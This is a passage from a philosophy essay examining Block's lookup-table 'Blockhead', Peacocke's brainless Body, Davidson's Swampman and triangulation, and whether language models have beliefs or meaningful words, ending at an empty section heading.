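In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block attacks a behaviourist definition of intelligence, by which he means having thought or reason at all. The definition goes back to Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Block first repairs the definition. Human judges are too easy to fool (Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk alone with ELIZA, a program he had written), so Block drops the judge and supposes, for the sake of argument, that we can define a sensible reply without mentioning minds. He also requires only a capacity to reply sensibly, since an intelligent person may be paralysed or playing dumb. On the repaired definition, a thing is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks.

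The usual objections to behaviourism don't touch this definition. A good actor can show every sign of pain without being in pain, but it is hard to see how anyone could pretend to be intelligent, in answer to every possible question, without being intelligent. Block designed his machine to do exactly that. A large team of programmers would prepare it as follows:

1. They list every string of sentences that someone could type in an hour. The list is enormous but finite, because a keyboard has a limited number of keys and a typist has a limited speed.
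2. They strike out every string that no one could read as a conversation in which the second party makes sense.
3. They record the strings that remain.

When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types out that string's second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds the strings that begin with all three sentences so far, picks one and types out the fourth. It repeats this until the hour is up.

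Block suggests that the programmers' work would be easier if they imitated one person, such as his Aunt Bertha. In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, he later renamed her Aunt Bubbles and arranged the list as a tree, with one reply to each thing the judge could say at each point. If the judge asks for an explanation of general relativity, Aunt Bubbles tells him to ask her nephew, the professor. If he types gibberish, she answers that her nephew warned her about weird messages.

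According to Block, this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", and all the intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers. If it makes a good pun, one of them thought of that pun for that point in that conversation. But he thinks that if engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is our own even though our parents raised us.

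Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. He claims only that at least one way of producing sensible replies, looking them up, is not intelligent. Beings that process information differently from us could still be intelligent, such as Martians who might reason by quite different methods and write good articles for our journals. Philosophers now usually call the lookup machine Blockhead, a name Frank Jackson gave it in 1993.

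### From intelligence to belief

Blockhead only types, and Block's subject is intelligence, so the example must be extended to other behavior and to belief before it bears on interpretationism. Block makes the first extension himself. He describes a robot whose eyes work like film cameras and send it a series of pictures made of black and white dots. The number of possible pictures is finite, and so is the number of possible series in a lifetime. Programmers could in principle list every series and store a movement for each, and the robot would then act in every situation as a person would.

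In *Sense and Content* (1983), Christopher Peacocke imagines a human body without a brain, which he calls the Body, controlled by a computer from Mars. The computer stores a vast but finite number of conditionals. Each specifies what a typical human with a certain past would do in response to a certain stimulation, and the computer makes the Body do it. The Body therefore behaves like one of us in all circumstances. Peacocke judges that it has no propositional attitudes and is only a "Martian marionette".

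With the marionette in place, the argument against interpretationism runs:

1. If interpretationism is true, then two systems that behave alike in every possible circumstance have the same beliefs.
2. There could be a machine that behaves in every possible circumstance as some human being would, and does so by looking up each response in a table.
3. The human being has beliefs, and the machine has none.
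4. So interpretationism is false.

This argument also applies to philosophers who have never called themselves behaviourists. Block says his machine refutes the claim that there can be no mental difference without a behavioural difference, and he names Davidson as someone who accepts that claim but rejects behaviourism.

### Does it matter that nobody could build it?

Block roughly estimates the size of the list. Psychologists once estimated that there are about 10^30 grammatical twenty-word English sentences. If 10^15 of them make sense and an hour's conversation contains a hundred sentences, the list has (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. The tree is smaller because it stores shared openings only once, but it is still too large. Even if the judge chose between only a hundred remarks at each of fifty turns, the tree would need 100^50,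 or 10^100, replies for the last turn alone.

Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. The behaviourist is saying what intelligence is, and such a claim has to hold even under different laws of physics, just as no change in physics would produce a married bachelor. Presenting the claim as a scientific discovery, like the discovery that water is H₂O, would not help. If water is H₂O, nothing could be water without being H₂O, so one possible exception would refute the identity. Interpretationism is a claim about what believing consists in, so it also has to hold in merely possible cases.

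An interpretationist may grant this and still doubt that intuitions about such a machine are good evidence. When we imagine Blockhead, we probably picture a tape or a jukebox, and the ones we know hold only a few dozen songs. We have no experience of anything that finds the right string among 10^1500 in a second or two. Block knows that such intuitions are easy to manipulate. He reports William Lycan's argument that someone who shrank to the size of a molecule and stood inside a person's brain would see only molecules bouncing about, and might find it absurd that they had anything to do with experience.

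Block answers that Blockhead strikes us as stupid because its processing is so simple, and that a longer list does not make the processing less simple. This seems right, so the machine's size alone is not enough to dismiss the example. But the size does give an interpretationist some reason to be less sure of her first reaction, particularly if she has strong independent reasons for her view.

### Is something wrong with what it says?

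In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that Blockhead lacks intelligence, but argues that this is because of faults in its linguistic behaviour, not because of its inner workings. If so, the example supports a kind of behaviourism. Ben-Yami sides with Wittgenstein in holding that, as far as psychology is concerned, "there may be chaos inside".

The typing machine's behaviour is easy to fault. Davidson's interpreter starts by noticing that Kurt says "Es regnet" when it rains and not otherwise. If the judge asks Blockhead whether it is raining, its reply depends only on what the judge has typed, so it is the same whatever the weather. An interpreter would therefore find no connection between Blockhead's sentences and its surroundings.

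Block considers the related complaint that Blockhead would know nothing about recent events in the Middle East. He replies that a system can be intelligent without following the news, and that the programmers could simulate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard nothing for twenty-five years. But Crusoe could tell us whether it was raining on his island. This seems to be a difference in behaviour between Blockhead and any human being, and it gives us a reason, without looking inside Blockhead, to deny that it has beliefs about its surroundings.

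Peacocke's Body does not have this fault. When rain falls on it, it says it is raining and puts up an umbrella, because a typical human would. If it says it will meet you at six, it turns up at about six. We can fix any defect a critic finds in its behaviour by adding the missing responses to the table.

Every lookup table is finite, which might seem to be a defect that can't be repaired. If Blockhead's table covers an hour of conversation, it has no reply in the sixty-first minute. Block points out that people have limits too, since no one could keep up a conversation for five hundred years. His imaginary opponent answers that people could go on forever if they had unlimited memory and never got bored or died, whereas the machine would still run out of strings. Block accepts this, but adds that describing these ideal conditions requires separating a person's memory and motivation from her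 ability to use language, and that a behaviourist isn't entitled to talk about such inner mechanisms. Interpretationists don't have to be behaviourists, and some will be happy to talk about these mechanisms, but in doing so they give up trying to find the fault in the behaviour alone.

### Is lookup the better explanation?

Interpretationists can also deny that Blockhead has beliefs if some other explanation of its behavior is more accurate, powerful and tractable overall. Lederman and Mahowald make this reply about ELIZA, whose mistakes we can predict from its stored responses but not from any beliefs.

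Block, who was a referee at a 1991 contest in Boston, reports that five of the ten judges took a version of ELIZA for a human. One judge complained that the program was trying to make things difficult for him and ended with "aren't you?". The program has a rule for swapping "me" and "you", but the rule doesn't handle a question tacked on to the end of a sentence. The program asked whether he would prefer it not to be true that he was trying to make this difficult for himself, and then left "aren't you?" dangling. A person could have predicted this reply by knowing the rule, but not by assuming that the program believed it was annoying the judge.

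Blockhead's programmers have by stipulation made no mistakes, so its replies never reveal the lookup in this way. The lookup and belief hypotheses then both fit every reply the machine gives within the hour, but only the belief hypothesis is easy to use for prediction. Knowing that the machine looks up its replies doesn't let us predict the next one unless we also have the list, which no one could read. If we treat the machine as an old lady who believes that her nephew is a professor, we can make a good guess. By the interpretationist's own standard, attributing beliefs to the machine does better here than the lookup explanation.

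The critic can improve her explanation by saying that the machine types whatever its programmers thought Aunt Bertha would say. This is about as easy to use and slightly more accurate, because it predicts that the machine will stop replying after an hour and that its replies will reflect nothing that happened after the recording. It appeals to the programmers' beliefs rather than the machine's, so an interpretationist can accept it. We explain the words of a letter by what its writer believed, without attributing beliefs to the paper, and we can treat Blockhead as an immensely long letter that covers every possible reply from its reader.

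This is a good answer to Block's original story, but it fails for a variation he adds in a footnote, in which the tape comes into existence by cosmic accident with exactly the same strings on it. Block says the machine would be just as unintelligent. But there would be no programmers whose beliefs could explain its replies, so we could predict what it types only by treating the machine itself as the believer.

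The ELIZA reply therefore works only because ELIZA is bad at conversation. Any lookup machine that someone might actually build would have gaps that an interpreter who knew how it worked could predict, so the reply works there too, but it fails against the flawless, accidental table that the philosophical argument requires.

### Can an interpretationist look inside?

The argument also assumes that interpretationists must treat two systems alike whenever they behave alike. Lewis's interpreter knows all the physical facts, including the lookup table. But the Body satisfies Lewis's own constraints about as well as Karl does, so she would need a further constraint from common sense to treat the table as relevant.

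One candidate is that a single belief should be able to affect many different thoughts and actions. Suppose Aunt Bertha learns that her nephew has broken his leg. She stops expecting him to drive her home, wonders who is doing his shopping and remembers to ask about the cast. One change in her explains all of this, and it is much the same whether she heard the news in the third minute of the conversation or the tenth. In Blockhead, the only trace of the news is the machine's position in the tree. The machine moves to one branch if the judge mentions the leg in the third minute and to another if he mentions it in the tenth. The programmers filled in both branches entry by entry, and the entries on one don't affect those on the other. The machine's position corresponds to the whole conversation so far, and nothing inside it corresponds specifically to the belief that the nephew has broken his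 leg.

Dennett made a different proposal in comments on an early version of Block's paper. As Block reports it, intelligence is the capacity to give sensible responses in a way that avoids an exponential explosion of search. If the judge has a hundred possible remarks at each turn, every extra turn makes the tree of possible conversations about a hundred times bigger.

Block's first main objection is that "avoids" is ambiguous. If it means postponing the explosion for long enough, a cleverly compact table might qualify, and if it means never having one, humans might not, since our methods may work only because we stop before the number of possibilities grows too large. He also objects that anyone who accepts Dennett's amendment has already conceded the main point, because the amendment places a condition on the inner processing.

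The second objection is decisive against behaviourism but does less damage to interpretationism. An interpretationist can still say that to have beliefs is to be a system whose behaviour is well explained by beliefs. She need only add that beliefs do not explain the behaviour well if the system produces each piece of it separately. This is a weak condition, but it concerns the system's structure, so she can no longer say that a believer's inner workings are irrelevant. Interpretationists have often wanted to say that so that aliens with an unfamiliar anatomy could have beliefs, though most aliens would still meet the weak condition.

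### Accepting that the machine believes

The remaining option is to accept that the machine has beliefs. Someone who thinks believing consists only in a pattern of behaviour should say that the Body believes it is raining when it puts up its umbrella. She can add that the comparison with a toaster is unfair, because a toaster can't hold a conversation.

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, report a consensus among philosophers that Blockhead would not be intelligent. That is not quite a consensus that it would have no beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald stress that interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have attitudes and does not require a believer to be intelligent or conscious. An interpretationist might therefore agree with Block that the machine is no more intelligent than a toaster and still credit it with beliefs, much as Dennett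 applies the intentional stance to a clam. But she would have to credit it with an educated adult's beliefs about professors, broken legs and general relativity, and it is odd to say that something with all those beliefs cannot think.

Block's other examples make this option more uncomfortable. He imagines someone who understands only English but has memorised replies in Chinese. A Chinese speaker who interpreted her words would attribute to her opinions on subjects she has never thought about. The interpretationist can answer that the woman's words do not fit the rest of her behaviour, since she may say in Chinese that the soup is poisoned and then eat it. The Body, which has no brain and is driven by a list, has no other behaviour to set against its words. The interpretationist therefore has to accept that it believes everything a typical human being believes, even if the list came about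 by accident.

A philosopher could accept all this without contradiction, but most people will find it more plausible that the Body has no beliefs than that behaviour alone determines what something believes. For them, the example refutes any interpretationism on which beliefs depend only on actual and potential behaviour. It does not refute a version on which beliefs depend on whether something in the system connects many pieces of behaviour, so that one belief can explain them.

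### Is a language model a Blockhead?

If a language model were a Blockhead, interpretationists who accept this condition would have to deny that it has beliefs. Millière and Buckner take the possibility seriously and remark that GPT-4 can seem like a thought experiment come to life. Its training text probably contained trillions of tokens and included the conversations of a huge number of people. Neural networks are also very good at memorising. In one experiment that Millière and Buckner describe, networks learned the labels of millions of examples even though the labels were random and followed no principle. The New York Times has sued OpenAI, GPT-4's developer, in a case that documents long passages of copyrighted text reproduced word for word.

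A student who finds an exam's answer key online may get full marks whether or not he understands the material. A similar problem in language models, called data contamination, occurs when the questions in a test also appear in the training text.

Millière and Buckner suggest treating the claim that language models are Blockheads as a null hypothesis, a default explanation that researchers keep until the evidence rules it out. They compare this to Morgan's Canon, a rule in animal psychology against explaining an animal's behavior by higher mental powers when a reflex or simple conditioning would explain it. They propose that the corresponding simpler explanation for language models is looking things up in memory.

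In its literal form, we can reject this hypothesis by counting. Consider a conversation of 1,000 tokens, which is about 750 words, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The number of possible strings is

50,000^1,000 ≈ 10^4,699

Nearly all of these strings are nonsense. But even if only ten tokens were sensible continuations at each point, there would still be 10^1,000 sensible strings. A model with 10^12 16-bit weights can hold 1.6 × 10^13 bits. Even at one bit per entry, storing a table of the sensible strings would take more than 10^986 models of this size.

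The table would still be too large even though it needs entries only for what the user might say. If half the tokens are the user's, it must cover 10^500 possible series of user remarks. The problem also arises in short conversations. A short sentence is about fourteen tokens, and with ten sensible choices per token, there are 10^14 possible strings of that length, more than the number of bits in the model.

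Real language models are too small to store even all of their training text. The largest version of Llama 2, released in 2023, has 70 billion weights, and its developers trained it on 2 trillion tokens. At 16 bits per weight, that is about half a bit per token of training text. Recording one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes nearly 16 bits without compression, and no known compression method reduces ordinary prose to half a bit per token.

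The calculation rules out a separate entry for every conversation. If a model replies sensibly to far more conversations than it could store, it must work out its replies from something shorter than a list of them. There are nearly 10^20 pairs of ten-digit numbers, and a table of their products would fill an enormous library. A pocket calculator can multiply any pair with a short program that applies the rules of multiplication. A language model must similarly have learned regularities in how people write.

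The calculation does not show what those regularities are like. In their newer survey, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) conclude that language models are not literally Blockheads, since they memorise only part of their training text and can write things that do not occur in it. They think a more sophisticated sceptical view deserves more attention. On this view, a model succeeds by interpolation, handling new cases by their similarity to cases that were common in training, and becomes unreliable where there were no similar cases. For example, it might have learned the puzzle about a kilogram of metal and a kilogram of feathers so thoroughly that it says they weigh the same even if someone changes one of the weights.

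Block anticipated a machine of this mixed kind. He observes that ordinary people in a long Turing test would get bored, misread questions and ramble. He suggests that a hybrid with a fairly small number of stored trees and a bag of tricks like ELIZA's might match them. This hybrid is a better null hypothesis than Blockhead because nobody can rule it out by calculating how much it would have to store. Evidence that a system lacks a complete table also doesn't count against its having a partial table supplemented by shallow rules.

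The hybrid does not threaten interpretationism, however. It would have gaps, so someone who knew its stored passages and its tricks could predict where it would go wrong, just as someone who knows ELIZA's rules can predict its dangling "aren't you?". The interpretationist can say that a machine whose successes and failures follow this pattern has few beliefs or none, and can say the same of a language model if it turns out to be such a machine. If the model's replies instead stay sensible where stored passages and shallow rules would fail, the comparison with Blockhead gives no reason to deny that it has beliefs. In either case, no actual language model can serve as the flawless table in the argument.

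### Copying without a table

A critic can make the same objection without the lookup table. Block says that his machine's remarks are echoes of intelligent people, and a language model's remarks may be echoes too, even if it has no list of them. Suppose a model matched human writers so well that attributing beliefs to it explained its behaviour in every conversation. The critic would say it still had no beliefs, because the whole pattern came from people who had them.

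She can point out that originality does not distinguish believers from copiers. Lederman and Mahowald describe a simple program that randomly replaces the names in a sentence with other names. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might produce "Plato was born in 1564". That sentence is meaningful and may never have been written before, but nobody would say that the program believed it. A language model that writes something new may likewise be combining old words in old arrangements.

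Copying of this sort explains some new sentences better than others. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and state facts under the new name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, joined the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. They take the name to refer to Robespierre. If it does, the model can't have copied that use of the name from its training text, because no one there had used it for him. The critic may answer that the model copied the human practice of giving things new names. But a child who learns to name her toys has copied that practice too. As the thing copied becomes more abstract, copying resembles Block's echoes less and learning more. Millière and Buckner point to a long tradition of empiricist philosophers, including Hume,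 who thought that flexible copying of patterns from experience could be the basis of intelligence.

Block's best example of an echo is Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both. He repeats the first grandmaster's moves against the second and the second's replies against the first. Jones uses no lookup table, and his play shows nothing about his own ability. If either grandmaster stopped playing, Jones would have to choose his own next move, and it would probably be a bad one. An interpretationist can therefore point to his potential behaviour and say that he never had the grandmasters' beliefs about chess. A language model can carry on without the people whose writing it learned from, so it is not an echo in the way Jones is.

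Block's paper ends with a more difficult example. He imagines a computer that starts with the position and velocity of every particle in your body and calculates what they will do next. It controls a robot, which behaves exactly as you would. The computer stores no responses, and the amount of calculation need not grow explosively, since it solves the same equations again and again. Block thinks that when you would be doing philosophy, the computer is only computing trajectories to mimic you. He adds that a computer could simulate your nerve cells or your psychology instead, and that these devices arguably have no intelligence either.

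This is the counterexample the critic needs, but Block is much less confident about it than about Blockhead. He says only that the devices are "arguably" unintelligent and that he has no space to complete the argument. Blockhead treats two conversations with the same news in them as unrelated, but the simulation of your psychology contains a description of the state you would be in if you had heard the news, and uses it to work out everything you would do as a result. Block replies that manipulating a description of thinking may not be thinking. He may be right, but this is a general doubt about whether a computer that follows a theory of the mind could have a mind, and philosophers disagree about that in a way they do not about Blockhead.

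Blockhead and the marionette both look up every response and get their behaviour from believers. To find out which of these features makes them seem mindless, we can compare them with cases that have only one.

| System | Looks up every response? | Gets its behaviour from believers? | Does it seem to have beliefs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacocke's Body | Yes | Yes | No |
| Block's tape, if it arose by accident | Yes | No | No |
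| Block's particle simulator | No | Yes | Disputed |
| A child who learns to talk from her parents | No | Yes, in large part | Yes |

The accidental tape copies nobody, yet it seems as mindless as the Body. The child has copied a great deal, and no one doubts that she has beliefs. Lookup, rather than copying, therefore seems to give Blockhead its force, as Block himself holds. In the footnote about the cosmic accident, he warns readers against inferring that the machine is unintelligent from the fact that its responses are echoes. By calling them mere echoes, he means that the processing behind them is of the most elementary kind.

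A system that copies believers without a lookup table is therefore a much weaker counterexample than Blockhead. We have good reason to look harder at its behaviour before attributing beliefs to it, because it learned from believers, but the child shows that something can learn from believers and still have beliefs itself. A critic who thinks that a language model could match us in every conversation and still believe nothing needs to find another difference between the model and the child, such as the child's direct experience of things like rain, which the model has only read about.

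## Does belief require the right causal history?

Under a causal-history condition on belief, what something believes depends partly on its past. A child might then have beliefs about rain because she has felt it, while a language model might have none because it has only been trained on text about rain. Davidson, whose interpreter learned Kurt's German by watching him in the rain, accepted such a condition. This may be surprising for an interpretationist, since two beings with very different pasts could be equally easy to interpret.

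### Swampman

In "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987), Davidson imagines standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes it. His body breaks down into its elements and, by coincidence, the tree turns into an exact physical copy of him, made of different molecules. The copy, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to go on writing articles about radical interpretation, and nobody notices the change.

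Davidson argues that Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends, because it has never met them. Millikan (2014), in *On Swampkinds*, quotes his stronger claim that he does not see how Swampman could "mean anything by the sounds it makes", or have any thoughts.

The claim about friends is easy to accept, because some descriptions apply to a thing only if it has a certain past. Davidson gives the comparison of sunburn, since skin in exactly the same condition is not sunburnt unless the sun caused it. Recognising a friend and remembering one's father also depend on the past in this way. It is less obvious that thinking does, since "He believes that it is raining" does not sound like a remark about anyone's past.

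Davidson's reason comes from radical interpretation. The interpreter works out what "Es regnet" means by finding out what leads Kurt to accept it. Davidson thinks these causes are more than evidence, because what a simple belief is about depends on what has usually caused it. Swampman has no such history on his first morning, so when he says "house", no house has ever played a part in his saying it.

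This is in some tension with the rest of Davidson's view. Suppose a radical interpreter met Swampman and followed him around for a week. He would say "It's raining" when it rained and then open an umbrella. She would have the same kind of evidence that she had about Kurt, and her theory would work just as well. Davidson can reply that by the end of the week Swampman has begun to acquire a past, and some thoughts with it. But it is hard to say how much of a past he needs before he has thoughts, and his behaviour will not change when he reaches that point.

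### Does a duplicate believe at once?

On the opposing view, a perfect duplicate has beliefs from its first moment. Anyone who predicts behaviour in Dennett's way will treat Swampman as a believer. If Davidson left milk in the fridge, Swampman will go to the fridge when he wants milk. If Swampman takes an umbrella, the same brain state moves his arm as would have moved Davidson's. It seems odd to say that Davidson would have taken the umbrella because he believed it was raining, but Swampman takes it for some other reason.

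Suppose you learned that you were the duplicate, created when lightning struck last night. You would conclude that you had never met your friends and that your memories of childhood were false. You would hardly conclude that you had no beliefs, since drawing a conclusion means acquiring a belief. Davidson can answer that a creature without thoughts couldn't draw the conclusion either, and would only make the noises of someone drawing it. That reply is consistent, but anyone who accepts it must also accept that a being just like you in every present respect has no thoughts.

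One could hold the more moderate position that Swampman believes that houses have roofs but has no beliefs about Davidson's friends in particular, because nothing connects him with those people rather than with exact doubles of them on some distant planet. On this view, history determines which individuals a belief is about, but not whether there are any beliefs.

Dennett was dismissive of the Swampman case, and in 1996 he compared it to a cow giving birth to something atom for atom like a shark. A biologist asked whether the calf was a shark would suspect a joke. The word "shark" has never had to cover an animal with a shark's anatomy but not its ancestry, and no discovery about sharks would settle whether it should. The same may be true of "belief" when something has a believer's physical makeup but not the usual causal history.

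This attitude is sensible for an imaginary case involving freak lightning. It is less helpful for language models, whose behaviour resembles ours despite their different history, because they exist and people have to decide what to say about them.

### What typed answers leave out

Marcia Cavell summarises Davidson's "Turing's Test" (1990) in her introduction to his *Problems of Rationality* (2004). On her summary, a judge who sees only typed answers can learn that a machine puts words together properly (syntax), but not whether it means anything by them (semantics). To learn that, she would have to see what in their shared surroundings causes its answers. The machine can mean something by its words only if it has a history of dealing with other people and with objects.

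Davidson objects that Turing's test "does not allow enough of what is outside to be observed", whereas critics of behaviourism usually object that the judge doesn't look inside the machine. He does not think seeing the machine's program would make up for this. According to Cavell, a companion essay compares knowing a computer's program to knowing the physiology of someone's nerves. Either might show that a system contains information, but not that it has that information in the way a thinker does.

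Suppose we shut Kurt in a room and let him pass notes under the door. An interpreter who knows no German would notice that notes containing "regnet" often contain "nass" and "Schirm" as well. She could learn to predict which words go together, but she could not match any of them to rain, wetness or umbrellas. Turing's judge doesn't notice this difficulty because she already speaks English and assumes that the machine's words mean what hers do.

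Davidson makes two claims here, and his claim about evidence is the more secure. If the judge can't see what the machine responds to, she is assuming something about its words that the test doesn't check. But she rightly makes the same assumption about a human pen friend's words. Davidson's other claim, that without the right causal history there are no beliefs to find, needs a separate argument.

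*Davidson on Turing* (2005) objects to this second claim. It accepts Hilary Putnam's view that having a concept of a particular person, Bob, can consist partly in a causal connection with Bob. It does not follow that a thing needs such connections to its surroundings to be rational at all. A machine that had never been in contact with anyone could have no thoughts about Bob, but that doesn't obviously prevent it from having thoughts about prime numbers. This objection seems right, but Davidson would answer that a thinker could not have acquired even the concept of a number without first dealing with other people and the things around them.

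### Triangulation

That answer rests on what Davidson calls triangulation (*Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, 2001), a three-way relation between two speakers and a world they share. Both speakers respond to the same thing at the same time, and each also responds to the other's response.

Suppose a girl and her mother both see a dog. The girl says "dog", and her mother smiles and says it back. Later the girl says "dog" when a cat comes in, and her mother shakes her head. Davidson says this is as simple as teaching a word by pointing, except that exchanges like these give words their content in the first place, rather than passing on a meaning that was already complete.

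Triangulation is meant to settle which of a word's causes the word is about. When the girl says "dog" at the sight of a dog, the causes include the dog, the light it reflects and the pattern on her retina. Nothing about the girl alone makes her word about the animal rather than the pattern. Once her mother is there, we can ask what they are both responding to. They have different retinas, but the chains of causes leading to their responses meet at the dog.

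It also gives the girl a way of being wrong. According to Cavell, Davidson thinks that a creature has thoughts only if it has the concept of a mistake, and that it can acquire this concept only by communicating. A creature that barks at dogs and cats alike has made no mistake by its own standards. The girl can notice that her mother responds differently to the cat, and realize that one of them must be wrong.

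The problem about causes is real, and an interpretationist should want a solution to it. The communication requirement is harder to accept, since it implies that dogs and infants have no thoughts. A dog that runs to the door at the sound of a familiar car seems to believe that its owner is home. Davidson concedes that his case for tying thought so closely to language is not "anything like a demonstration or proof".

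If Davidson is right, though, a model trained on text alone might at best have some beliefs about which words follow which. It has never responded to a dog together with someone else, and text is the only thing that both it and its trainers have responded to.

### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave a similar argument in 2020, when language models generally learned from text alone. Goldstein and Levinstein retell it in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* Two people live on separate islands and talk by telegraph through an undersea cable. An extremely intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns the patterns in the messages well enough to imitate one of the speakers. The octopus can pass for a human as long as the conversation stays on familiar things. Then one islander invents a catapult and starts discussing it. Bender and Koller think the octopus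 will be lost, because it can't connect the new word, or any other, with things on land.

The story combines a prediction with a principle. The prediction is that the octopus will give itself away, but whether it does depends a good deal on what it has overheard. Two islanders' small talk won't contain much about levers or projectiles, whereas a language model's training text includes mechanics textbooks and histories of siege warfare, so a model can say plenty about a newly invented catapult. The principle is that a system that has encountered only words can't know what the words are about. No amount of sensible talk about catapults would refute this principle, because the islanders can't tell from the octopus's messages whether it knows what its words are about.

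Goldstein and Levinstein doubt the principle, though they have no firm view of what the octopus can represent. A clever enough reader can form hypotheses about what sort of world would produce the text it reads, much as scientists worked out that there were things too small to see. The comparison is imperfect, since those scientists began with things they could see. The octopus has an advantage over a text-only model because it can build its hypotheses from experience of its own sea, where it may have watched a rock sink or thrown a shell.

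### Connected through other people

Another reply doesn't require the model to work anything out. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that cats cause people to write about cats, and that this writing affects the internal states of models trained on it. So there is a causal chain from cats to the model, though it is longer than the one from a cat to your eye. A representation also doesn't have to be caused by the thing it represents. A falling barometer represents a coming storm, but a drop in air pressure causes both the reading and the storm.

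Long causal chains, however, make it harder to choose which cause a state is about. The causes of a model's "cat" states include cats, people's opinions about cats, keystrokes and files. We need a reason to say that these states are about the animals rather than the opinions.

Belief might require the right causal history if a state represents what it evolved, or was otherwise selected, to track. Millikan, the best-known defender of this approach, denies that a duplicate of a person formed by cosmic accident would have beliefs, because it has no evolutionary history. Goldstein and Levinstein use the example of toads, which have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects. Toads with these states caught more flies, so on this view the states represent such objects. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is a similar kind of selection, since it keeps the weights that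 reduce the loss. They doubt it matters that mutations are random while changes to weights are not.

If they are right, language models meet a condition that Swampman fails. But it is not clear what pretraining selects for. It rewards a model for matching human writers, including their mistakes, which suggests that the model's states have the function of tracking what people say about cats. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that tracking the world may be the best way to predict what people say. That is plausible where writers are usually right, but that is also where it is hardest to tell whether a state has the function of tracking the world or tracking what people say. Post-training on checkable tasks gives a better reason to think that some of a model's states have the function of tracking the facts.

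Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) offer a different reason, from the philosophy of names. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye 2025) describes Mandelkern and Linzen's example. Lucy has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. She reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats this to her teacher. Her claim is about Peano, and it is false because Gödel proved the result. Lucy has never met Peano, could not pick him out of a crowd and has no true beliefs about him, but her use of the name refers to him because she got it from people who use it to refer to him.

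Mandelkern and Linzen think the same may hold for language models. Bender and Koller had said that a model receives only the forms of words, which don't by themselves determine what the words refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the model receives "forms with particular histories of meaningful use". If Lucy can borrow the name from a website, perhaps a model can borrow it from its training text.

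Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, distinguishes this position from a stricter one, on which only chatbots refer to things because, unlike pretrained models, they have received human feedback during post-training. He thinks the stricter position leads to absurdity. Suppose a pretrained model is already so good that post-training leaves all its weights unchanged. The stricter position then implies that the model refers to things only after post-training, even though it is identical before and after.

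Søgaard's case would not persuade Davidson, who accepted the same result about Swampman. But it is harder to dismiss than a case about a man created by lightning, because developers copy and store models all the time. On the stricter position, someone might have to check the training records to learn which of two identical files could refer to Peano.

Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, they have shown only that a model's words refer to things. Goldstein and Levinstein treat whether the model has a mind as a separate question. They imagine someone who recites French sentences phonetically without knowing any French. He has beliefs whether or not the sentences mean anything when he says them. Likewise, a model's sentences might have meaning even if the model has no beliefs.

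### Do meaningful words need intentions?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a speaker's words mean something on a given occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions, and that language models' outputs are meaningless because the models have no such intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case for the first premise mostly concerns ambiguity. In one example, Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they naturally take her to be talking about sports equipment. Yet what she said seems false. If it is, her word "bat" meant the animal, as she intended, even though every listener had good reason to understand it differently. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think the point is general, because any string of marks could belong to countless possible languages. Something has to connect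 the speaker with one of them, such as British English, in which "boot" can mean part of a car.

They allow our intentions to be implicit, so we don't have to recite them to ourselves before we speak. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and it is enough that the first led her to speak. This protects them from an obvious objection, which Koťátko (2025), in *Struktura, intence a automatismy řeči*, raises against Davidson's own intention-based theory of meaning. Much human talk is automatic, with one familiar phrase prompting the next. Koťátko suggests that if we call language models parrots for this, we should be ready to call ourselves parrots too.

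He also describes a case where speakers can't rely on habit. A Czech and a German share a cell in São Paulo, and neither speaks Portuguese or the other's language beyond a few words. They must agree on a plan, so each has to choose words he thinks the other will understand and fill the gaps with gestures. It is very hard to describe what they are doing without mentioning intentions.

The second premise, that models lack the intentions, is the one that matters for belief. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for it:

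- The tokens that a model processes often aren't meaningful units such as words.
- Each token enters the model as the same list of numbers whatever it means, so "bat" looks the same in a zoology book and a cricket report.
- The same kind of network can process images, brain scans or proteins, and they see no way for it to register that its tokens stand for language.
- Training only ever teaches a model to predict tokens, so any implicit beliefs it had would be about tokens.
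- Models pick tokens partly at random, and may give inconsistent answers to the same question. When Sita tells someone how to reach New York University by subway, she may choose between different wordings, but they all express what she believes about the route.

Goldstein and Levinstein explain that a token such as "bat" has the same list of numbers only at the start. Each layer of the network then revises the list based on the preceding text, so the numbers for "bat" after a paragraph about caves soon differ from those after a paragraph about cricket. This doesn't prove that the model has two concepts, but it removes the reason given for thinking that it can't. The claim about training also leaves out post-training that rewards correct results.

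An interpretationist will have a more basic objection, that most of these reasons concern a model's internal workings. She decides whether a model has intentions by asking whether they would explain its behaviour well. If a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals by mentioning bats, and goes on to describe how they hunt, we can predict its answers very well by supposing that it means the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye need to show that intentions require more than this. Otherwise they are assuming that interpretationism is false, and can't use their conclusion as an argument against it.

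### Can a model defer?

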